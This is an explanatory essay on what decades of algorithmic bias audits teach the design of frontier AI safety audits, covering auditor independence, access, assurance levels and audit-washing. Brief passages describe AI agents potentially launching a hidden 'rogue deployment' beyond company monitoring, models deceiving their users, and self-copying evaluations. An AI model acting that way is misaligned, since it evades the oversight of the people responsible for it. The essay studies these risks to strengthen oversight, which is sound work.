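# What bias audits of algorithms can teach safety audits of frontier AI models

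## Two kinds of audit and where they came from

In an algorithmic audit, an auditor examines an automated system against a stated expectation, standard or claim and reports the findings to the company, a regulator, a court or the public. Since the 2010s, researchers, journalists, companies and regulators have used these audits mainly to look for discrimination in software that screens job applicants, decides who sees an advertisement or recognises faces. An audit that tests whether a system treats or affects groups of people differently is called a bias audit.

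Frontier safety audits are newer than bias audits. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a safety audit examines one of them, or the company that develops it, for dangerous abilities (such as skill at breaking into computer networks), dangerous behaviour or inadequate safeguards. The first laws requiring outside audits of this kind date from 2026. Designers of frontier audits can learn from the longer record of bias audits, including its many failures, to the extent that the two kinds of audit are alike.

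### What makes an examination an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, describes an audit as comparing a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. The expectations may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own advertising.

A 2026 review applied this comparison to a frontier developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published a risk report in which it argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the report along with non-public material from the company, and found in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. The finding would stand even if the risk were in fact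 very low, because it concerns the support for the claim.

"Evaluation" is a looser word than "audit". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses it for any systematic assessment of an AI system's abilities, behaviour, safety or effects. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions, usually marked by machine) is one type of evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes an audit as a formal process that an organisation runs, and an evaluation as the test it gives the model during that process. A score on a set of hacking exercises is thus an evaluation result. It becomes audit evidence when someone compares it with, for example, a developer's statement that the model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack.

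In a red-team exercise, people or automated agents try to make a system misbehave, adapting their tactics as they go. Because they act like attackers, their success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter the same failures. An impact assessment is broader and more open-ended than an audit. As Raji and colleagues describe it, the organisation responsible for the system usually does the assessment itself, and records likely consequences and trade-offs as well as measurements.

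This vocabulary is not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the technical examination and "assurance" for a review that also covers a company's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Because usage varies, a company can announce that its product has passed an audit without the public knowing what the audit involved.

### First, second and third parties

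Auditors in older industries sort audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a supplier has kept to its contract. For example, a public agency buying face recognition software might demand a bias test under its contract. In a third-party audit, a supposedly independent body takes on the specific task of auditing, usually against standards set beforehand. Raji and colleagues give two examples of third-party auditors: the US Food and Drug Administration, when it examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, and the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar.

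The Facebook example shows a difficulty with this classification. Raji and colleagues reserve "external" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the company being audited, so a consultant the company hires may count as a third party but not as external. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, instead classifies hired contractors as second parties and only auditors without a contract as third parties. Companies have an interest in using "third party", the more flattering label. When pymetrics, a vendor of candidate-screening software, marketed a study of its product as a third-party audit, many researchers protested in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that several of its employees had co-authored it.

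From here on, "third-party" means, in its wider sense, any body that is meant to be independent, whoever pays it. Establishing whether it is actually independent requires evidence.

Journalists and academics who investigate a system uninvited do not fit well into either scheme. Raji and colleagues note that such investigations do not conventionally count as audits, though they have produced some of the most striking findings of algorithmic bias. These investigators took the word "audit" from another source.

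### From paired testers to algorithms

In the 1970s, economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. The method later spread to jobs, mortgages and car sales. Two applicants, matched as closely as possible except for race or sex, approach the same landlord or employer, and researchers compare how they fare. The applicants may be hired testers who appear in person, or they may exist only on paper. In the paper version, researchers write résumés of equal merit, randomly choose which employers receive one from "Emily" and which receive one from "Lakisha", and count the replies.

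The paper version gives a cleaner comparison, because any two human testers differ in more than race. Both versions rely on deception, because a landlord who knew about the test would behave differently. This history comes from *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014). The paper also points out that scholars accepted the lack of consent because the evidence was so important, and that researchers kept the statistics simple enough for a judge to follow.

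Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method on internet platforms. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. But one company may handle nearly all of a country's online searches, so an audit of search results is an investigation of that company. They expected this work to resemble investigative reporting, and they expected the companies to fight back.

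Sandvig and colleagues listed five designs. In a *code audit*, researchers read the program itself. This approach had a precedent in air travel. American Airlines had arranged its SABRE booking system to favour its own flights, and in 1984 a US regulator ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code audits would work well on modern platforms. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, publishing it can help spammers, and even experts often cannot tell from the code alone what a system will do when it runs on real data.

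In a *noninvasive user audit*, researchers survey people about what a platform showed them, or persuade them to share their search records. This doesn't disturb the platform, but it cannot isolate causes, and it relies on people's memory and candour. In a *scraping audit*, a script sends the platform many queries and stores the answers. A journalist at The Atlantic used this method to find that Netflix sorted its films into 76,897 micro-genres. Scraping may breach a platform's terms of service and, according to legal advice one of the researchers received, US computer-misuse law.

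In a *sock-puppet audit*, the closest of the five to the résumé study, programs pose as users through invented accounts. A *crowdsourced audit* instead uses many real people, paid or volunteer, to carry out tasks the researchers set. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five, partly because of a legal distinction they found absurd. The law appeared to forbid researchers from using a program to act as a user but to allow them to hire a person to do the same tasks.

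Only the code audit depends on the company's cooperation or on legal compulsion. Outsiders could use the other four designs without permission, and these uninvited audits became one of three traditions in bias auditing. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, analysed a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. In the *Gender Shades* study, independent researchers tested commercial face analysis systems. The US government's standards institute had run vendor tests for years without comparing demographic groups, but after the study it compared them and found some groups up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

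Another tradition is internal auditing. By 2022 Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter all had teams for it, though they rarely published their findings. Amazon is a well-known exception. It dropped a planned hiring algorithm after its own review showed that the algorithm discriminated against women. The last tradition is the audit required by law. In the United States, legally required bias audits began with New York City's rule on hiring software, which was passed in 2021 and has been in effect since 2023.

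### What a frontier safety audit examines

Safety auditing arose largely separately from bias auditing. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares the growing field of ethics and accountability audits with newer, less developed safety efforts, such as the red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

Most of those efforts start with a model's abilities, meaning what it can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, for example, tracks scores on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simplified versions of tasks such as a model copying itself to other computers. Evaluators also study tendencies, or what a model does of its own accord, such as deceiving the people it works for. Abilities and tendencies aren't enough to determine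 the risk, because a developer's safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring) may stop a capable model from doing harm. Security matters too, because a thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it with the safeguards removed.

The organisation itself, last on the list, has had the least scrutiny. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* sets out five categories of audit, only one of which tests the AI system itself. The others cover training design, deployment plans, security, and institutional governance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise want auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices as a whole. They say such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, when most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary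 user, worked for days or weeks, and examined only the model.

Audits have since begun to examine companies as well as models. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make it robust against serious countermeasures. Testing one finished model could not have answered the question, because the answer depended partly on how well each company monitored its own agents.

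Few organisations do this work. Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce at only a few hundred people:

| Organisation | Type | Size, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | about 21–50 staff |
| Apollo Research | evaluator focused on deception by AI models | about 15–20 staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | government body | over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year |
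| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | government body | substantially fewer resources than the UK institute |

Smaller specialist organizations work alongside them, including SecureBio on biological risks. The two government bodies have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

Nearly all of this evaluation happens at the developer's invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve in partnership with developers, and the three without company involvement all concern Chinese models. METR takes no payment for the work but accepts access and free usage. In the autumn of 2026 developers went further and pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles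 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, which would make their work an audit in the strict sense. Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

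### Why the lessons may not carry over

A bias auditor usually studies decisions that a system is already making, such as rejecting applicants, and records of those decisions should in principle exist. A frontier auditor often looks for harm that nobody has seen yet, from abilities that may be hard to foresee. Manheim and colleagues recall that people assumed text-only models could not pursue plans with many steps until a program called AutoGPT made them do so in early 2023. No earlier internal audit had tested for this. The difference is one of degree, though, because frontier models also cause harm now. Criminals already misuse them, and the audit scope that Brundage and colleagues propose includes present harms such as emotional dependence and the encouragement of self-harm.

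The two kinds of audit also differ in what random sampling can detect. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. A test with about 400 applicants in each group will detect that gap four times out of five, at the usual level of statistical significance. Suppose instead that a model gives real help with a serious attack once in a million conversations. A random sample of ten thousand test conversations would contain no such case 99 times in 100. Frontier evaluators therefore search for the worst case instead of sampling ordinary use, and the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on how badly the model could behave.

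Publication is the remaining difficulty. News that a hiring tool favours men embarrasses the vendor and may help the women the tool rejected, but a detailed account of how a model assisted with a pathogen could help the next person who tries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk, along with commercial sensitivity, as a reason for showing some safety information to evaluators and not to the public. The danger is real, but Brundage and colleagues think it explains only part of the secrecy in current reporting. Sandvig and colleagues had described an earlier version of the problem: Reddit published most of its ranking code but withheld the part that spammers would exploit. They also discussed the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's proposal to let trusted experts inspect secret algorithms on the public's behalf. METR's team at Anthropic now works on much the same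 principle.

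## Three views of how much carries over

People who study AI audits disagree about whether a few trusted experts, working in confidence, can replace public scrutiny. Supporters of public oversight think that bias audits have failed mostly where companies controlled them, and that frontier audits will fail the same way unless some institution takes that control away. Supporters of confidential assurance draw more on the work of accountants, aviation inspectors and hired hackers than on bias audits, and want private experts to examine secrets that the public will never see. Sceptics think audits leave power with the companies and are used instead of firmer rules.

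The main statements of the public-oversight and sceptical views date from 2022 and 2023. They concern hiring tools, face recognition and social media, so applying them to frontier models requires some extrapolation. Only the confidential-assurance view comes from people writing about frontier developers.

### The public-oversight view

The case for public oversight starts from the fact that outsiders exposed many of the best-known failures of algorithms. Raji and colleagues credit this work with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and redesigned products. After Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, repeated outside audits showed that the discrimination continued.

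Insiders miss such things for ordinary reasons. A company that sells software to police departments focuses more on those customers than on the people they police. Internal auditors also tend to work on problems they can measure. Critics faulted Twitter, Facebook and the hiring vendor HireVue for concentrating on fairness while neglecting harder questions, such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked.

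Yet most of the laws and proposals that Raji and colleagues examined relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control. Other industries had used different arrangements for decades, so the researchers compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, transport, healthcare and other fields, and grouped the differences under five design features.

*Target identification and scope* covers who gets audited and on what question. A regulator that cannot audit everyone can use complaints to decide whom to audit. In one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems such as bad streets, so a regulator that waits for complaints will overlook some problems there. Raji and colleagues want the audit question to be narrow. They consider "Is there bias?"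 too vague, but an auditor can answer whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination.

*Independence* depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, how long the auditor stays with one client and what else the auditor sells. Raji and colleagues cite experimental evidence that audits are less accurate when the auditee pays, and they propose having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay. They are less sure about forcing auditors to rotate between clients. A new auditor brings a fresh perspective but may need months to understand a large platform's data.

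*Auditor privileges* are access and legal protection. Every audit system in the comparison gave auditors some access to confidential information, whereas outsiders who investigated AI products often received legal threats. Raji and colleagues call this lack of access the most significant weakness in AI auditing. Auditors with only partial access can still miss serious problems. A study of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that its auditors had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

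*Professional standards* cover training, methods and accreditation. Food safety inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and training and peer review made them more consistent in a randomised trial. But very detailed standards can lead auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

*Post-audit action* is what must happen after an audit. Raji and colleagues want a register of all audit results, but would require only that a summary be open to the public or to vetted applicants. They would also like AI auditors to have a board like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States created the PCAOB to inspect financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. It keeps a defect in an audit firm's work private if the firm fixes it within twelve months.

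Raji and colleagues use these features to make their central argument, that an audit may be functionally no different from one the company carries out itself if the company picks the auditor, pays for the audit, decides which product and which questions it covers, chooses what the auditor may see, and has no duty to act on the report. The company can then steer the result at every step without anyone lying. Nor can it make up for control over one feature by being generous with another. For example, access may be of little use if the auditor is afraid to report what it finds, a possibility that Raji and colleagues raise but leave to future research.

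Their evidence comes from a wide range of industries, mostly in the United States, and they describe it as selective and incomplete. It shows that badly designed audits fail in similar ways in many places, which makes it likely, though not certain, that AI audits will too. They also see value in internal audits, as long as these are not the only check.

People who work in the field mostly agree with the diagnosis. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people, of whom 56 had taken part in an AI audit. Of those surveyed, 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits and 82 per cent wanted it to require disclosure of at least the key results. Among the auditors, 80 per cent had recommended changes that the company never made. Auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits, so their support for a mandate is weaker evidence than their reports of being ignored. Respondents agreed less about the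 details. They ranked accreditation of auditors near the bottom of their priorities, and the paper raises the concern that it could shut out the journalists and community groups who had uncovered harmful systems.

### The confidential-assurance view

Brundage and colleagues agree that companies should not assess themselves, but they doubt that public information can ever be enough to judge a frontier developer. Some of the riskiest models may never be released, or may go only to selected customers. Publishing details of safeguards can help people break them. Much of the evidence is also hard to understand without specialist training. If they are right, the public has to rely on the word of either the developer or an expert to whom the developer has given access.

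Financial auditing is the main precedent. Accountants routinely read a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that investors rely on, without publishing the records. Brundage and colleagues take from aviation the practice of examining a whole system, including the people who run it. They also take a warning from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which showed what can happen when a manufacturer does too much of its own certification. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and this work shows that an auditor can behave like an attacker during the test and still help the client fix the weaknesses afterwards.

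The auditors would be private organisations, some charities and some businesses. Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to recruit enough experts or keep up with new models. They also prefer not to give any single institution all the power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, partly through a body modelled on the PCAOB. This body would be much like the board that Raji and colleagues want, but would oversee a narrower profession. The developer's directors, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

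Brundage and colleagues insist on auditing the whole company because of what they call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines a part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while a riskier model is in use inside the company. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once it has tools and can work through long tasks. Or the public interface may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

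Audits will differ in how many of these errors they can rule out, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. A level describes how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, and at each higher level the auditor takes less on trust. The levels are not safety grades, so an auditor could in principle conclude at a high level that a company's safeguards are terrible.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), auditors examine one system. They query several versions of the model, switch its filters on and off, read the reasoning it writes out before answering, and see a small selection of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They will probably miss abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal. They will also miss undisclosed models and differences between documented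 and actual practice, because they accept most of the company's statements without checking them.

AAL-2, moderate assurance, extends to the company's practices. Auditors interview staff in several departments, read decision records and samples of logs, and rerun some of the developer's own evaluations. They also check that the model they test is the one customers use. This is enough to catch negligence, or a developer that reports only its favourable results. Auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

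At AAL-3, high assurance, auditors may examine any model, process or decision, and they stay for years. They inspect the inside of models, monitor changes continuously, and track computing power so that a large secret training run would show up as unexplained chip use. Most concealment should fail, but a company could still hide something by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

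At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This level is inspired by arms control and could be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a new method of evasion, or chips compromised before delivery.

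| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | usually a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | achievable now |
| AAL-2 | months | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | several years | several million dollars a year | uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | continuous | several million dollars a year | uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

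The costs are rough guesses, and the later dates assume large investments that had not yet begun. Only AAL-1 was feasible when the paper came out. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also suggest embedded auditors as one way to provide the continuous monitoring that the top two levels need. Developers began to admit similar evaluators in the autumn of 2026, but an AAL-3 audit requires more than that kind of access.

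A difficulty for this view is that the most feasible level of audit also relies most on the company's word. An AAL-1 audit of a single system, by an evaluator the developer invited and with access the developer set, comes close to the arrangement that Raji and colleagues regard as little better than a self-audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. Their answer to the rest of the objection is to label the audit honestly, so that nobody mistakes limited assurance for high assurance.

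### The sceptical view

Sceptics doubt that better labels or better institutions would be enough. The AI Now Institute, a US research institute critical of the technology industry's power, made the fullest case for this view in 2023. It distinguished audit requirements, which oblige a company to test, document and explain what it does, from "bright-line" rules, which forbid certain practices outright. It argued that companies can absorb procedures such as audits as a cost of doing business and carry on much as before.

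The institute points to the industry's comfort with audits. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others publicised their own tools for auditing AI or assessing its effects. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and praised the voluntary framework of the government's standards institute. This support suggests that companies did not expect the policy to burden them much, though it does not prove that the policy is weak, since companies may also support rules that work.

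Another complaint is that nobody has settled what auditors should look for. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to deal with "systemic risks", a phrase broad enough to let an auditor focus on whatever threatens the company least. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any template to capture.

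The institute also objects to who ends up doing the work. Laws that open company data to researchers depend on a large body of well-funded researchers, which does not exist, and they leave the company in control of access. Proposals to involve the people an algorithm has harmed would place an even greater burden on those with the least time and money, and the company can present their participation as a form of consent. Meanwhile, people lose sight of whether the system would be just even if it worked perfectly.

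Much of this criticism is aimed at making audits the centrepiece of policy, and the institute credits independent investigations such as *Gender Shades* with prompting public action. It wants the law to protect researchers who collect data without permission. It also favours inspections in which a regulator tests for the breach of a specific rule and can question executives, as Australia's competition regulator did when it examined the ranking algorithm of the travel site Trivago. Finally, it wants companies to publish how they make decisions about their algorithms, which might reveal more than a technical test.

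Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, add a concern about who will do the audits once the law requires them. They studied the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, along with the marketing and lobbying of firms that hope to do the audits. They fear that traditional audit firms will eliminate ambitious methods through standardisation, or lose them through layers of subcontracting and tight deadlines. They based this forecast on the firms' habits and plans, before there was much of a record of audits under either law.

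The claim that audits displace stronger measures is the hardest part of the sceptical case to test, because it depends on what legislators would have done otherwise. The AI Now Institute itself accepts that audits are politically easier to pass than outright limits. The claim holds if companies offered audits to prevent such limits, but not if the limits never had enough votes to pass.

### How audit-washing works

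Audit-washing, the use of a weak, narrow or misdescribed audit to make a system look acceptable, gives the sceptics their most concrete evidence. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, explains that this often happens when a company audits itself without clear standards. An outside reviewer may not help if the company supplies the standard. After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often makes companies obtain an outside assessment of their privacy programmes, but the assessor measures each company against goals the company set itself. One such assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, although during the same period Google had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

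A critical report can also fail if the company is free to ignore it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an audit of its civil rights record. Two years later, in an 89-page report, the auditors called some of its decisions serious setbacks. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them, and it was not obliged to adopt any. The head of one civil rights group said the recommendations were only as good as the action Facebook took on them.

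Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software, audit-washed its product using a method from one of its opponents, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. Clearview announced that its product was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by the ACLU's method for testing the accuracy of face recognition. As Raji and colleagues point out, this did not address the main objection to the company, which was how it had obtained its database of faces. That practice had led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

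The claim worked as publicity because a result on one question sounded like a judgment of the whole product. The same could easily happen with frontier models. A developer might truthfully announce that a respected evaluator had found no dangerous biological abilities in its latest model, and leave readers thinking that someone had also checked its security. Brundage and colleagues would call the reader's conclusion an abstraction error, and it becomes audit-washing when the company encourages it.

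Goodman and Tréhu also warn of subtler harms. An audit of a hiring tool can lend respectability to the dubious psychology behind it, and so legitimise a product that perhaps should not exist. A measurable standard can also become the most that companies do, because they have no reason to do better than pass. Still, in their German Marshall Fund paper, Goodman and Tréhu welcome the spread of audits and ask lawmakers to specify who conducts each one, what it covers, why it is happening and how the auditor will reach a judgement. The paper's best example of a serious audit comes from the Netherlands, where the national Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against a published framework and failed six. A government inspecting its own agencies has easier access than a private auditor would, but the case shows that an audit can publicly reach an unwelcome conclusion.

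### Where the views part

All three camps agree that it is not enough for a company to examine itself, that an audit needs a clear standard, and that an accurate answer to a narrow question can mislead. They also want the law to protect outsiders who test systems in good faith.

The three views give different answers to the questions below. Few of the answers appear in the sources as explicit predictions about frontier models, but each follows from the arguments above.

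| Question | Public-oversight view | Confidential-assurance view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders find the worst problems without a company's help? | Often, if the law protects them | Less and less, because the decisive evidence is internal | They can find harms, but the burden falls on people with few resources |
| Can a company choose and pay its own auditor? | Auditors will go easy on clients who pay them | It can work under strict safeguards, but other ways of paying would be safer | Commercial auditors will soften the rules to suit their clients |
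| Will clearer standards and pass marks help? | Yes, if each audit asks a precise question | Yes, if auditors remain free to look beyond the set tests | Companies will meet the standard and go no further |
| Does the public need to see the findings? | Yes, because companies act under public pressure | A fair summary is enough if directors and, where needed, regulators see the rest | Facts about how a company makes decisions matter more than test results |
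| Will ordinary users and affected groups improve audits? | Yes, they notice harms that insiders overlook | Somewhat, but most of the evidence needs expert interpretation | Companies will treat their participation as approval |
| What will laws that require audits achieve? | Little, unless they also secure independence, access and follow-up | Wider adoption, so that careful developers do not bear the costs alone | More paperwork and less pressure for outright limits |

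## What auditors can learn from outside, and when they need access inside

Supporters of public oversight and supporters of confidential assurance disagree about how much an outsider can discover without a company's help. Bias auditors have years of experience working from outside, much of it from sock-puppet audits, which test a system with invented users. These audits work well for detecting discrimination, which shows up as a difference between averages, but much less well for detecting dangerous abilities, which may appear only when someone skilled looks for them.

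### How a sock-puppet audit works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a CV-screening tool treats typically white and typically Black names differently. They write 2,000 CVs and make two copies of each, identical in schooling, work history and everything else except the name. They submit all 4,000 copies and record whether the tool accepts or rejects each one. Then they compare the two copies in each pair. Here is an invented result:

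| | Black name accepted | Black name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White name accepted | 900 pairs | 100 pairs |
| White name rejected | 60 pairs | 940 pairs |

The tool accepted 1,000 of the white-named copies (50 per cent) and 960 of the Black-named ones (48 per cent), a gap of two percentage points. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers look only at the 160 pairs in which the tool accepted one copy and rejected the other. If names made no difference, about 80 of these pairs should favour each group.

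McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, measures how far the split is from even. The researchers take the difference between the two counts, subtract one, square the result and divide by the total, which gives (100 − 60 − 1)² ÷ 160, or about 9.5. Chance alone would produce a value at least this high in about two of every thousand audits. With a tenth as many CVs and the same proportions, the gap would still be two points, but the split would be 10 to 6 and the test value about 0.6. Chance would produce a value at least that high nearly half the time, so the researchers could not tell the gap from luck.

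Researchers can run these tests without the company's consent or knowledge, because they need only the access an ordinary applicant or customer has. A company that doesn't know about a test can't prepare for it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that query tests work on any kind of system, because they don't depend on how it works inside.

### Names on CVs and advertisements on Facebook

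Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired audit of 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real American job postings, they invented four pairs of candidates, changing only the name within each pair. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave a yes answer for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. This gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in an earlier field experiment with 108 large US companies. None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

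Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They asked for the judgement as a score, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. But in the rankings, candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first, which was about as large as any effect of race.

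The two papers used different CVs and instructions, so their results can both be right. Neither result can establish whether a hiring product on the market is biased, because the vendor adds its own instructions and software to the model. Auditors can draw conclusions about the product from an outside audit of the model only if they test the product too.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested a live product. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to adjust the delivery of housing advertisements so that the people who saw each one would roughly match, by race and sex, the people who could have seen it. The researchers could not turn this correction on or off directly, but they inferred that Meta applied it to any advertisement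 labelled as housing. So they ran pairs of identical advertisements for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses, and labelled only one copy in each pair as housing. They targeted lists of 30,000 people from North Carolina voter records, balanced by race and sex, and spent $20 on each copy.

They ran 36 pairs, half of them to measure race. In all 18 of those pairs, the racial mismatch exceeded 10 per cent without the correction and fell below 10 per cent with it. But across all 36 pairs, corrected advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 per cent.

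Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit advertisements, where its effect seemed much weaker. About 60–65 per cent of the people who saw the uncorrected hair-product advertisement were Black. Labelling it as a housing advertisement cut that share to 43–44 per cent, but labelling it as a job or credit offer cut it only to 55–60 per cent. This part of the study used one advertisement and three audiences, so the evidence is only suggestive.

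The settlement also provides for an official reviewer, which Meta proposes and pays, subject to the department's consent. The reviewer checks Meta's calculations using summary data from Meta, but runs no test advertisements and receives no cost information. Researchers with an ordinary advertising account therefore learned things that the reviewer could not. This is good evidence for the public-oversight view, at least where the company sells the service to the public.

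### What outsiders miss

A paired test can show that a name changed a decision, but not what in the system made the name matter. Gao and colleagues suspect that the racial gap reversed because developers trained their models further to make them behave better. Their results fit that explanation, but to confirm it they would need to compare a model before and after that training. Similarly, Imana and colleagues did not know the exact audience mix that Meta was aiming for, so they estimated it from the average result of the corrected advertisements.

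Invented users also reveal little about the real ones. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) used about 497,000 internal records from Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, covering five years and seven stages of hiring. Men and women fared almost equally overall, but there were large inequalities between salary levels, age groups and gender identities. A sock-puppet auditor would find such gaps only if they thought to vary those traits, and would not learn who actually applied. Even the agency lacked key information about how its vendor's software matched candidates to jobs, so an auditor with full access to the agency may still lack inside access to the vendor.

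Precise estimates are expensive because they take many queries, and each query costs money. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of queries by choosing them more carefully. Their program trains two stand-ins for the audited model that must both match the answers received so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap probably lies between the two, so the program next queries the model on the examples where the stand-ins disagree most.

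On a hate-speech filter that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to measure the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. The reduction was smaller when they tested a commercial model on job biographies, where the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. With a looser error limit of 0.05, it needed 148 instead of 212. The method also requires examples with known correct answers and known group membership.

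Auditors can also share the work. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that hospitals, employers and charities query a model with their own private records and share only the counts. But in one simulation with 20 honest auditors, adding two who invented their counts was enough to make a biased model look fair. The researchers' defence gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent from round to round. It stopped clearly unfair models from passing even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, though it assumes that they don't coordinate.

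Both methods make averages cheaper to measure. Neither is much help in finding a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

### When the company objects

Outside auditors often have to break a website's terms of service, which commonly forbid false accounts and automated data collection. Christian Sandvig had described the legal risk in a 2014 paper. In 2016 he, three other researchers and a journalism organisation sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Two of the researchers, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring websites to see how the sites ranked the candidates, and they feared that this would be a crime.

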